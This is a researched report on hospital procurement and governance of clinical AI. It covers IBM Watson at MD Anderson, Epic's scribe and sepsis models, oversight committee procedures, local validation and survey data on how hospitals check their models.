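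MD Anderson's project with IBM shows how expensive joint research can be when the hospital does pay. IBM's question-answering system, Watson, became famous for winning the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In June 2012, the hospital signed its first contract with IBM to build an Oncology Expert Advisor, which would combine patients' records with the medical literature and help cancer doctors elsewhere match MD Anderson's care. The initial price was $2.4 million, according to MIT Technology Review, but the hospital eventually paid IBM about $39 million.

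IBM and the other firms on MD Anderson's Watson project had billed the hospital $62.1 million by August 2016. That total excludes the hospital's own staff time and computers, according to *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* in Becker's Hospital Review. Most of the money that didn't go to IBM went to the consultancy PwC, which prepared the business plan. News reports of PwC's share range from $21 million to $23 million.

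Auditors from the University of Texas System, to which MD Anderson belongs, reviewed the purchasing and found that six of the seven service agreements had skipped competitive bidding and that the IT department had not approved the project, Fierce Biotech reported. They also found that fees were "consistently set just below the amount that would have required Board approval". The trade magazine CIO reported that almost all of the spending on IBM and PwC went ahead without the board's approval, and that MD Anderson extended the IBM contract 12 times. When a spending threshold applies to each agreement separately, a project can grow in steps without anyone having to justify its total cost.

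The hospital also spent donations before it had received them, according to Engadget (2017). William McRaven, the chancellor of the university system, acknowledged that the hospital had paid contractors whether or not they finished the work originally agreed. He said that research goals shift, which often made the first contracts irrelevant, and that the records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the revised goals. His description of research is fair, but the incomplete records are a reason to write each new goal into the contract before paying for it.

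The goals did shift. The Advisor began with one group of blood disorders, added five more types of leukaemia after eight months, and later expanded to lung cancer. In 2016 MD Anderson replaced its old electronic health record system with Epic's, and nobody adapted the Advisor to the new one. IBM ended its support for the pilot on 1 September that year. By then its agreement with the hospital stated that the system "is not ready for human investigational or clinical use". The change of record system may have hurt the project as much as the purchasing did, because clinicians have little use for software that cannot read current records.

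IBM called the research a success and said that the Advisor's recommendations had agreed with experts 90% of the time. The auditors had looked only at purchasing and expressly gave no opinion on the science, so their findings do not refute IBM's claims. However, agreement with experts in a pilot is not evidence that patients would have done better.

MD Anderson's officials were responsible for seeking bids and approvals, and they did not do so. The audit does not show that IBM pushed them to break the hospital's rules. IBM influenced the hospital more through Watson's fame and through promises that, in MIT Technology Review's judgement, both IBM and the hospital inflated. MD Anderson later invited competitive bids for a successor, without excluding its earlier partners. In 2022, IBM sold its Watson Health business to a private equity firm, which turned it into a separate company called Merative.

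### The record vendor's own scribe

Ambient scribes have produced a newer conflict, this time between vendors. In June 2025, Epic's online marketplace, which offers other companies' software that connects to its EHR, listed 12 ambient scribes. The Emory researchers found that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals on Epic belonged to an organisation that had installed or was installing one. Three products (Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor) accounted for more than 80% of the installations.

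In August 2025 Epic announced its own AI scribe, built with Microsoft's technology and due early in 2026. The other scribe companies now had to compete with the firm that ran the marketplace, controlled the connection to the health record and knew which hospitals had bought from them. A hospital that had already signed with one of them could keep the product its doctors had learned to use or switch to one that might need less work to connect.

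Epic's scribe could well help poorer hospitals. After adjustment for size, ownership and other traits, 58.0% of Epic hospitals in the lowest quarter for operating margin had adopted a scribe, against 67.6% in the highest. If the difference is partly due to cost, a scribe that comes with the EHR and needs no separate connection could narrow it. The danger is that hospitals choose it for convenience, the independent companies lose their customers, and Epic later has less reason to keep the price low or the quality high. Hospitals would then find it harder to leave, since few would replace their whole record system to get a better scribe.

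Particle Health, a company that moves patient records between organisations, sued Epic in 2024, alleging that Epic had unlawfully used its control over records to keep Particle out of the market for software used by insurers. Epic denies this. In September 2025 a federal judge in New York ruled that several of the claims were plausible enough to go forward. The suit does not concern scribes, but companies that compete with Epic's scribe depend on Epic for access to records in much the same way.

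### Small hospitals and bargaining power

For the smallest hospitals, the EHR vendor's tool may be the only realistic one. In the United States, critical access hospitals are mostly remote and have about 25 beds or fewer. Of those that used predictive AI in 2024, 90% had models from their EHR vendor and only 36% had models from a third party, according to Chang and colleagues. A hospital this small is unlikely to employ a data scientist or a lawyer who specialises in software, and connecting a separate product could take up its whole IT staff. Refusing bundled tools on principle would leave its patients without any AI tools. But these hospitals also check their tools less than others do, so they rely on the vendor's testing as well as its software.

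Among for-profit hospitals with predictive AI, 79% used a third party's models and only 25% used their EHR vendor's. Many for-profit hospitals belong to chains that can choose one product for dozens of sites, so they can offer a vendor more business than a single hospital can. Independent hospitals could also pool their demand. Many already buy drugs and supplies through group purchasing organisations such as Vizient and Premier, which negotiate for their members. For AI, a group could test a product once and ask for the same audit rights for every member. Pooling would give hospitals more leverage over an AI scribe company than over an EHR vendor, whose customers cannot credibly threaten to leave.

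A published contract can also help the next buyer. After the Royal Free's agreement with DeepMind became public, other trusts could see what terms the company had accepted and ask for terms at least as good. A hospital also has more bargaining power before its staff depend on a tool, because it can still walk away. Once they depend on it, the vendor knows that withdrawal would disrupt the wards.

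Building tools in-house gives a hospital the most control, but few independent hospitals can afford it. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 55% of those in health systems had built some of their own, compared with 23% of independents. So had 56% of the market leader's customers, compared with 38% of other vendors' customers, so hospitals often build tools while also buying from a strong vendor. With generative AI, a hospital that writes its own software usually still pays to use another company's model, which gives that company some control over price and updates.

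Clinicians and managers at the Quebec hospital wanted it to value in-house projects more, because these grew out of needs on the wards, but they agreed that it lacked the money and staff to support them. One manager pointed out that a public hospital has no mandate to sell what it builds, so a company would eventually have to get involved. They also wanted some cheaper changes: a lawyer specialised in digital contracts present at signing, a chief data officer, and a single body to screen companies' offers before these reached the clinical teams.

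## How an oversight committee reviews a tool

Several large health systems in the United States already have the kind of single screening body that managers in Quebec wanted, an oversight committee that reviews AI tools. These committees follow much the same steps. Someone states what the hospital needs, and reviewers sort the request by risk and read the vendor's evidence. They then test the tool on the hospital's own patients and decide whether it can go live.

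Two health systems have described their review procedures in detail. UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, began with a separate working group for each tool and added a central committee once it had several tools to keep track of (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022, *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*). Advocate Health, which operates in the south-east and Midwest, based its FAIR-AI framework on a literature review, a workshop with 33 specialists, and 23 interviews with leaders, developers, clinicians and patients (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence*). The people who designed these procedures wrote both accounts, so the accounts are better evidence of how a review should go than of how often it stops a bad tool.

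*Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Kim, Boag and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 89 professionals, 70 of them from the partner organisations of the Health AI Partnership, which include Duke, Mayo Clinic and Kaiser Permanente. It identifies eight decision points. An organisation chooses a problem, decides whether AI can be part of the solution, defines success, designs the workflow, tests the tool before clinical use, rolls it out, monitors it, and eventually updates or withdraws it. Of the 70, 12 held clinical roles and 34 held technical ones, so the study reflects the views of people who build and run AI more than those of people who use it.

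### The request

At Advocate Health, a review starts with a "business owner", the leader who will be responsible for the tool. For a clinical tool, the owner must be a clinical leader. The owner fills in a form with the problem, the intended use, the expected benefits, the worst that could happen, the evidence on how the tool performs, and any approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. At UW Health, the requester answers the basic questions on the form before meeting the committee. If the committee takes up the idea, it appoints a specialist sub-committee to complete the rest. In both systems, the reviewers then have a defined use to judge the tool against.

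This step often fails because the request starts from a product. Interviewees told Kim and colleagues that a clinical leader with a vendor connection could begin a purchase without any central evaluation, and that simple decision rules could often solve the problem with fewer resources than AI. They also warned that well-funded departments such as radiology and cardiology could get their problems solved before paediatrics or women's health. A request form does little to correct this, because it records only the requests that people had the time and money to make.

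Some tools come into use without anyone asking the committee to review them. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that UW Health may be using AI its committee does not know about, especially where a vendor has embedded it in a larger product and does not market it as an algorithm. Parker, Economou and Silcox, in *AI Governance in Health Systems*, studied six US health systems and found that some had their IT and purchasing offices check for such tools. The checks still missed some, and staff found it hard to tell when an upgrade had added AI to existing software. Because the EHR vendor can get its products onto the ward most easily, it can also most easily bypass the committee.

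### Sorting by risk

A committee that studied every tool equally closely would soon fall behind, so FAIR-AI starts with a screening. A data scientist and the business owner go through ten questions, including whether the tool could do more than minor harm, records people, touches on consent or end-of-life care, or produces output that users would struggle to understand. If every answer is no, the tool is rated low risk and skips the in-depth review. Any yes leads to a longer set of questions, after which the tool is usually rated moderate or high risk. High-risk tools go to the full committee.

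Under FAIR-AI, a single high-risk answer makes the whole tool high risk. Wells and colleagues chose this rule over a points score because a total can hide one serious danger among many harmless features. On several questions "uncertain" also counts as high risk, so a vendor gains nothing by leaving out evidence. An ambient scribe records people, which counts as high risk, so it goes to the committee however accurate its notes are. A sepsis alert cannot be low risk because it supports a diagnosis, and it stays high risk while it still needs testing on local patients.

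The two systems also differ in what they review. UW Health's committee leaves out models with no clear connection to clinical care, such as one that predicts whether a patient will pay. FAIR-AI covers these, but excludes simple scoring systems, physical devices that contain AI, and research in which patients consent to the use of AI. FAIR-AI's broader scope seems safer, because a prediction about payment could affect how a hospital treats someone, but it creates more work.

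The weak point of FAIR-AI's sorting is that one of the two people doing it wants the tool. Wells and colleagues note that, after discussion, the two may change a screening answer so that the tool counts as low risk. This is reasonable if it clears up a misunderstanding, but it means the decisive judgement can happen before the committee hears about the tool. About half of the tools reviewed at Advocate so far have come out as low risk. Wells and colleagues accept that different reviewers might sort the same tool differently. Having a second data scientist re-sort a sample of the low-risk tools would show how often reviewers disagree about them.

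### The vendor's evidence

Reviewers next look at how the vendor built and tested the tool. The health systems in Kim and colleagues' study searched the literature and checked whether a tool worked equally well for different groups, whether anyone had tested it on patients like theirs, and whether it would fit their software. Vendors often did not have this information or would not share it. Wells and colleagues want screeners to be able to reject a request with inadequate documents, because searching for the missing ones slows the review. Smaller organisations have less choice, and Parker and colleagues found that governance teams of one to three people sometimes concentrated on the performance figures that developers reported.

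Published advice is not much help to a committee reviewing a tool, especially at a small hospital that buys all its AI, where choosing products is most of the work. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, reviewed frameworks from 2019 to 2024 and found that they often assumed extensive resources and paid less attention to choosing outside products than to most other steps.

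Epic's first sepsis model, released in 2018, shows why reviewers need to check what a reported performance figure measures. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested the model at Michigan, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. A committee that read only the AUROC could have been misled even if Epic had said nothing false.

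The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model's score could partly reflect the doctor's judgement. When other researchers counted only the predictions made before treatment began, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing. A committee should therefore ask the vendor of any alert how well the alert performs before staff have acted.

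### Testing on the hospital's own patients

UW Health requires local validation and clinician review of every predictive model, whether bought or built in-house. Its data scientists report statistical accuracy and practical measures, such as the number of alarms and the number of patients staff must assess to find one case.

The best-known example is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. The researchers counted a stay as flagged if the score reached 6 before staff had intervened. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 cases. Its AUROC was 0.63.

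These counts give a sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases the model caught) of 33% and a specificity (the share of patients without sepsis it correctly did not flag) of 83%. The results look much worse as numbers of patients. Of every 1,000 admissions, about 70 have sepsis. The model catches 23 of them and misses 47. It also flags 17% of the 930 patients without sepsis, which makes 158 false alarms. Nurses and doctors would therefore get 181 alerts, about 13% of them correct. The exact counts give 12%, because the actual rate of sepsis was slightly below 7%.

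Most of the 23 patients were probably getting treatment anyway. The researchers found that the model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about five in every 1,000 admissions. By that measure, the hospital would have to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up.

### What the committee could do with the result

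A committee with these figures could refuse the tool, raise its alert threshold, or have a small team check alerts before calling a doctor. Epic responded to the study by saying that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would produce fewer false positives, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is true, but a higher threshold also misses more cases, and the model was already missing two thirds of them. A checking team would protect the ward from false alarms, but the team would still have to deal with them.

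A better model was the more promising option. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. With the threshold set at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the older version on the same patients at the same sensitivity.

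Michigan was one of the four sites, so its results for the two versions can be compared. The table gives the published rates as patients per 1,000 and adds Oregon Health & Science University, which had the highest share of correct alerts.

| Per 1,000 patients | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 2, Michigan, 2024–25 | Version 2, Oregon, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have sepsis | 70 | 41 | 64 |
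| Cases caught | 23 | 25 | 38 |
| Cases missed | 47 | 16 | 26 |
| False alarms | 158 | 163 | 112 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 13% | 13% | 26% |

At Michigan the new version missed far fewer cases, but staff would have noticed little difference in the number of false alarms. The comparison is rough because the later test included emergency visits and defined sepsis differently. The later test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases instead of 60%, although an alert might not have helped patients who were visibly ill on arrival.

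According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version for live predictions by August 2025, but more than 100 were still using the first. Those organisations could usefully consider whether to switch. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the original model and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65, which supports Michigan's result.

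### The silent test

Past records are tidier than live ones because late results have been added and staff have corrected mistakes. A silent test therefore runs the tool on live data without showing its output to staff. The IT department connects the tool, data scientists compare its predictions with what happened to the patients, and clinicians help judge the disagreements.

Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The hospitals first trained the model on about 250,000 of their own patient visits. From March to August 2024, it scored patients every 15 minutes across 198,494 visits, without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC was 0.89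 under the sepsis definition used to train the model, 0.94 under the one Medicare uses to judge hospitals, and 0.85 under the one public health officials use to count cases.

The test also showed the hospitals the trade-off at each threshold. At a score of 9, the model caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all visits, and only 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, about 20% of the flagged patients had sepsis. At a score of 9, half of the correct alerts came at least 3.4 hours before the sepsis began. Epic's figures for the new version were similar, which suggests that training on local records had largely closed the gap between the vendor's results and the hospital's.

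The best time for a silent test is before staff depend on a tool. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently, but the four health systems already relied on sepsis alerts, so the new version went live first and the researchers studied it afterwards. Live alerts can make a model look more accurate than it is, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

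Hospitals also have no agreed way to run these tests. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led from the university found huge differences in how silent trials around the world were run and what they measured. If a committee hears that a tool has passed a silent trial elsewhere, it should therefore ask how long the trial lasted and what counted as a pass. Even a good silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to the alerts. Neither Dutta and colleagues' study nor Wong and colleagues' shows that the second version saves lives. One study of the original model reported 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis after a hospital introduced an alert. Dutta and colleagues consider that study highly prone to bias because it identified cases from billing codes and may have picked up milder ones after staff became more alert to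 sepsis.

### Differences between groups of patients

Reviewers can use the same test results to check whether a tool works less well for some patients. FAIR-AI requires evidence of good performance in all key subgroups and treats a tool without that evidence as high risk. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients. At the four systems in Wong and colleagues' study, performance mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group, and age, sex, race or ethnicity did not seem to explain any major departures from this pattern.

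These results are reassuring, but both studies counted patients as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures or antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the records will not show those cases, and a model that also overlooks them will look accurate. A similar problem affected an algorithm that used patients' past healthcare costs to measure how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm treated them as healthier than equally ill White patients. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found this in 2019 by comparing the predictions with patients' illnesses.

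A hospital may also have too few patients in a group to measure a model's performance reliably. Only 36 of the sepsis cases at Mass General Brigham were in patients recorded as multiracial or of another race. If a model caught 60% of those cases, the true figure could easily be 16 percentage points higher or lower, so the hospital could not rule out a serious gap between this group and others. Some of Kim and colleagues' interviewees suggested setting different thresholds for groups in which a model performs differently. A lower threshold can catch more cases in a group for which the model performs badly, but it will also cause more false alarms in that group. The Health AI Partnership has since produced a framework called HEAAL to help organisations check for such problems at each stage of adoption.

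### The workflow plan and the decision

An alert is useful only if somebody has the time and authority to act on it. The workflow plan has to state who receives the output, what they should do next and what happens when they disagree with it. Kim and colleagues place this step before final testing, which makes sense because the right alert threshold depends on who has to respond. Their interviewees wanted the people who would use a tool to help design the workflow, since developers tend to know little about how a ward runs.

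Reviewers can estimate the workload from the validation results. The first sepsis model produced 181 alerts per 1,000 admissions. If a nurse needed ten minutes for each, they would take about 30 hours. A plan that does not account for those hours probably relies on nurses working faster or ignoring some of the alerts. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

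The workflow also affects the risk category. FAIR-AI can treat a tool that could cause more than minor harm as moderate risk if the workflow controls that harm well enough, for example by having a person check each output. This is sensible if the reviewer checks carefully, but if the reviewer is a tired doctor with forty notes to sign, the tool may actually be high risk.

For high-risk tools, Advocate's committee can allow use under high-risk conditions, permit only a pilot or research study, or refuse. An approved tool gets what FAIR-AI calls a Safe AI Plan. Its business owner has to confirm at regular intervals that staff still use it as approved, that the data have not changed substantially and that it is delivering the expected benefits. High-risk tools also need regular training for users and a label that explains the tool and summarises the review. (Later sections cover who sits on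 these committees, whether they can really refuse, and how the checks after go-live work.)

By 2022, UW Health's process had led to ten deployments, two retirements and one decision to stop a tool before it went live. One retired model had predicted busy days in an emergency department, and the hospital no longer needed it after increasing its regular staffing. The committee may have stopped only one tool because it was lenient, or because weak proposals dropped out before the formal decision. Liao and colleagues do not report how many requests failed earlier, so readers cannot tell.

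### Whether review takes too long

Leaders and developers at Advocate Health worried that a bureaucratic review would make the organisation fall behind its competitors. Clinicians could make the stronger objection that delaying a good tool can harm patients. Dutta and colleagues cite evidence that each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

There is little data on how long reviews take. Wells and colleagues report no review times, although a quick screen was enough for about half of Advocate's tools. Kim and colleagues' interviewees said that validation alone could take many months, and Mass General Brigham's silent test took five and a half months. A delay of that length was probably worthwhile for the sepsis alert. Hospitals that adopted the first version without testing it got a tool that missed most cases and gave mostly false alarms, and nobody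 has yet shown that the second version saves lives. A scheduling tool that staff can easily check would not justify the same wait.

Small hospitals may have too few cases to test a tool thoroughly. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals had 102 sepsis cases between them in the five and a half months, or about nine a month each. Measuring a sensitivity of 60% to within five percentage points takes roughly 370 cases, which one of these hospitals would need more than three years to collect. It would do better to pool its results with similar hospitals, and Wells and colleagues suggest regional partnerships for reviewing high-risk tools.

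Sharing would help larger systems too. Kim and colleagues describe health systems repeating one another's work on the same products, mostly because vendors leave them to establish basic facts about performance. A purchasing group could save much of this work by testing a product once for all its members, but each hospital would still have to choose its own alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version of Epic's sepsis model, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far more false alarms than it expected, or miss many more patients.

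## Who sits on the committee, and whether it can refuse

Once a hospital has tested a tool, someone needs the power to act on a bad result. In principle the oversight committee has that power, but in practice it depends on what the committee may decide, its members, its budget and its place in the hierarchy.

The committee's mandate matters most, because it can stop a purchase only if another department has to wait for its approval. For example, the purchasing office might not sign a contract, or the IT department might not connect a tool, until the committee agrees. The committee also needs the support of senior leaders. MD Anderson paid the bills for its Watson project even though the IT department had not approved it.

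Who sits on a committee determines which problems it is likely to notice. The frameworks that Hussein and colleagues reviewed generally recommend data scientists, developers, clinicians, experts in ethics and law, and patient representatives. Two of the frameworks put specialist panels under an executive-level committee so that, for example, people with IT expertise could lead the monitoring. The specialists can then report to people who can refuse a tool, although those executives may be the ones who wanted it. A committee also needs paid staff, because without them it cannot test anything and has to rely on what the vendor sends.

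### Blocking a purchase or giving advice

The fullest account of how committees see their own power comes from radiology, where the use of AI is most mature. For *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025) interviewed 22 people, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom, from 15 institutions between March 2024 and March 2025. Eight were radiologists, eight came from a group that consisted largely of medical physicists and clinical scientists, three were clinical researchers, two worked in industry and one was a former regulator. Only ten had helped to govern AI at their own hospital, so the evidence on how committees work comes from a small group. All but one of the American participants worked at academic medical centres, which tend to adopt technology early.

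Some participants' committees could block a tool. Several Americans described rounds of tests that a tool had to pass before anyone could use it, and a British clinical scientist called the committee's process a gateway, mainly for commercial products. Another American sat on a committee that rarely rejected anything. It sent requests back for better documentation or a stronger justification, partly out of concern that people would "find ways to go around it" if it refused too forcefully. The same participant thought that committees elsewhere saw themselves as a "toll booth" and turned away tools they did not expect to be useful.

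How realistic this worry is depends on the tool. A radiology department cannot easily install software that flags head bleeds without the committee knowing, because the IT department has to connect it to the imaging system, but a doctor who wants help with a diagnosis can open a chatbot on a phone. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, a survey of doctors who specialise in hospital inpatients, two thirds reported using AI in clinical work although their institution had neither integrated nor endorsed it. The survey shows how little a refusal would achieve by itself for software that needs no connection to the hospital's systems, though not that refusals drive doctors to unapproved tools, since these doctors had no approved one. For software that needs no such connection, a committee would probably do better to approve an acceptable alternative quickly.

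The difference between blocking and advising is also smaller than it sounds. If a department cannot buy a tool while the committee's questions are open, sending the request back three times amounts to a refusal. The questions are only advisory if the department can buy the tool anyway. A committee's power therefore depends on whether the purchase can go ahead while it waits for an answer.

### Committees that volunteers start

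Ganesh and colleagues found that hospital committees tended to form when a few motivated clinical staff decided that somebody should be checking the AI. They call these people "governance entrepreneurs", after political scientists' term for people who spend their own time and reputation promoting a new policy. The work was part of the job for some, but many did it unpaid, and medical students and residents (doctors still in training) did some of the testing. In Britain, a few applied for short-term grants from fellowships or charities to keep the work going.

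Volunteers gave these hospitals checks they might otherwise have lacked, but a committee of volunteers is fragile. A resident who has learned to test a tool will move on when the training post ends. Junior staff may also find it hard to refuse a request from the head of their own department. Ganesh and colleagues observe that the entrepreneurs had to justify their role and win support from senior managers, and that some hospitals' committees could enforce their decisions while others could only offer guidance.

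Many of the people pressing for stronger governance were physicists and clinical scientists, and some felt that their hospitals overlooked them. One British clinical scientist said that the profession seldom reaches senior levels in NHS trusts, so managers "wouldn't even know to come and find us". Several argued that if hospitals expected them to advise on quality assurance, they should also have a say in what the hospital bought. In Abbott's terms, they were claiming a task that no profession yet controlled. They had something to gain from it, but they also had a good case. A British clinical scientist recalled a radiologist who was already using AI tools and believed that a CE mark, which shows that a product meets European requirements, meant that a tool would work on the hospital's own patients.

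The founders' interests affect what a committee looks at. One American physicist noticed that radiologists concentrated on software that detects disease, while physicists cared more about how the scanner produces the image. The physicist worried that nobody was writing a policy for all AI in radiology. Another committee began with radiology, widened its remit to all medical imaging, and may eventually cover the whole of medicine. Membership also varied. One committee had doctors, imaging scientists, nurses, IT staff and an ethicist, while a British one included patients and also had a parallel patient panel. (A later section discusses whether such seats give patients influence.) The American physicist wanted to add a section chief and ethical and regulatory experts, but doubted that so large a group would be efficient.

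A committee that covers only radiology will miss most of a hospital's AI. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals that used AI for at least one purpose in 2025 reported about nine of the questionnaire's 16 uses on average, including billing, scheduling and messages to patients. An American radiologist in Ganesh and colleagues' study called the arrival of AI a "slow boil", in which a department one day realises that it has five tools and is not really tracking the quality of any. Participants also disagreed about whether AI was a medical device that needed strict checks or just another piece of software, which can determine whether a tool reaches a committee at all.

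Decisions about generative AI look more centralised. In *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science*, 22 of 36 respondents at US clinical research institutions described a top-down approach to adoption. This is consistent with the radiology interviews, because executives can decide what to adopt and leave the checking to volunteers lower down, who then have no power to refuse.

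### What a committee can demand from vendors and purchasing offices

Even a committee with a clear mandate may be unable to get the evidence it wants. A British radiologist described NHS procurement as "very rigid". Buyers ask each company for evidence and score what it sends, but the process gives them no way to test the competing products on the trust's own scans. The radiologist was trying to persuade procurement colleagues to treat AI differently but expected it to be hard, because the existing method is the legally agreed one. Fixed scoring is worth keeping because it protects a trust against favouritism, but a trust could perhaps make a local test one of the things it scores.

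Vendors are a further obstacle. Several of Ganesh and colleagues' participants said that manufacturers were reluctant to offer trial periods, and some did not know how long a trial should last. A committee can refuse to consider a product without a trial, but this puts pressure on the manufacturer only if it wants the hospital as a customer or a competitor will offer a trial. In September 2025, ten leaders of six Minnesota health systems met to discuss their needs. They said that vendors' information was often insufficient for an informed decision, according to Nong, Schulte and colleagues (2026) in the abstracts of the *2025 Advances in Learning Health System Sciences (AiLHSS) Conference*. They too found it difficult to set the scope of governance as AI spread through their ordinary IT tools.

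Central funding does not remove these problems. In 2020 the British government paid the full cost of stroke-detection AI in English NHS trusts, and it later set up a fund to help trusts deploy other AI tools. Participants told Ganesh and colleagues that the quality of oversight still depended on what each hospital could afford. One radiologist worried that some places were working in a "slightly dodgy" way because they lacked the infrastructure to do it well.

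### Three ways to govern in academic medical centres

An earlier study found that governance varied considerably even among the best-equipped American hospitals. For *How Academic Medical Centers Govern AI Prediction Tools*, Nong, Hamasha and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 people at 13 academic medical centres between October 2022 and January 2023, before generative AI reached most hospitals. They distinguished three types of governance, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance*. In the well-defined type, the centre has explicit and thorough procedures for reviewing models. In the emerging type, it adapts its existing procedures for the EHR or clinical decision support software. In the interpersonal type, one person decides whether to introduce a model, with no consistent requirements for evaluating it.

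Under the interpersonal type, one person can refuse faster than any committee, but the decision depends on that person's judgement and standing. A more senior colleague can overrule it, and the next holder of the post may apply different standards. The emerging type benefits from using a body that staff already know, but reviewers used to fixed rules, such as a warning about two drugs that interact, may not think to ask whether a model performs worse on their own patients or will get worse over time.

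Nong, Hamasha and Platt (2024), in *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers*, used the same interviews to examine whether governance covered fairness. They left the subject until the end of each interview to see who would raise it unprompted. Participants from nine of the 13 centres mentioned equity or bias, but only four centres made it a priority, generally because one person cared about it, so the choice of members there directly affects what gets checked.

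In one of their examples, reviewers found a problem that a test of accuracy alone would have missed. A centre was considering a model that predicted which patients would miss their appointments, so that clinics could book a second patient into the same slot. The reviewers asked who misses appointments, and realised that many were people who used wheelchairs or had no transport. If those patients did turn up, they would have to compete for a double-booked slot. The model could therefore make things worse for them even if its predictions were accurate.

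The 13 centres are too few to show how common each type was, and the people interviewed were mostly informatics officers and data leaders, who may know little about how nurses see the process. The study is also nearly four years old, and some centres with emerging governance in 2022 have probably set up full committees since.

### What hospitals report about checking

In the national survey, 66% of US hospitals with predictive AI in 2024 named a dedicated committee or task force as accountable for evaluating it, according to Chang and colleagues. Department heads came next at 60%, then a committee for clinical decision support at 56%, a senior executive at 55% and IT staff at 41%. Only 3% named none of these, and most named more than one.

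Chang and colleagues liken this overlap to the three lines of defence in banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the models. But in a bank the three groups have different tasks, and the auditors are independent of the people they audit. The hospital figures do not show that hospitals divide the work this way, or that any of the accountable parties can refuse a tool.

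Most hospitals also reported testing their models on local data and monitoring them after launch, but fewer did so consistently.

| Check on predictive AI, 2024 | At least a few models | All or most models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

About 3% of hospitals said they checked no models for accuracy, and about 5% said they checked none for bias. Nearly all the others that did not report a check answered "don't know". A committee at a hospital that answered "don't know" is unlikely to be acting regularly on the results of any checks. The true rates of checking could be somewhat higher than those in the table, because another department may have run tests that the respondent had not heard of. They could also be lower, because hospitals report on themselves and a "yes" could mean anything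 from a careful study to a quick look at a few records.

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias, while the share that tested any hardly changed. Hospitals do not seem to need a committee to test their models. 82% tested for accuracy and 66% named a dedicated committee, so at least 16% tested without one. These figures cover only predictive AI, and by 2025 more hospitals were using generative AI. An ambient scribe does not produce a single score that can be compared with what happened to the patient, so a committee that is good at testing sepsis alerts may need new methods and new members to evaluate a scribe.

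### Poorer hospitals check less

Hospitals with less money are less likely to check their models. A *Health Affairs* study of 2023 data found that hospitals were more likely to test models for accuracy and bias on local data if they had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or built their own models. It warned of a "growing digital divide" that could threaten patient safety, Healthcare Dive reported.

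Interviews at academic medical centres help to explain why. One participant told Nong, Hamasha and Platt that the hardest part of governance was paying for it, and that the centre had about half of a statistician's time, plus some of the participant's own and a faculty member's. If a large teaching hospital can spare only this much, a small one may have nobody. Another participant said that smaller hospitals "typically just take the vendor package". But the people describing small hospitals in these interviews did not work in them. Ganesh and colleagues likewise had no access to staff at poorly funded hospitals and relied on what their participants had heard from colleagues elsewhere.

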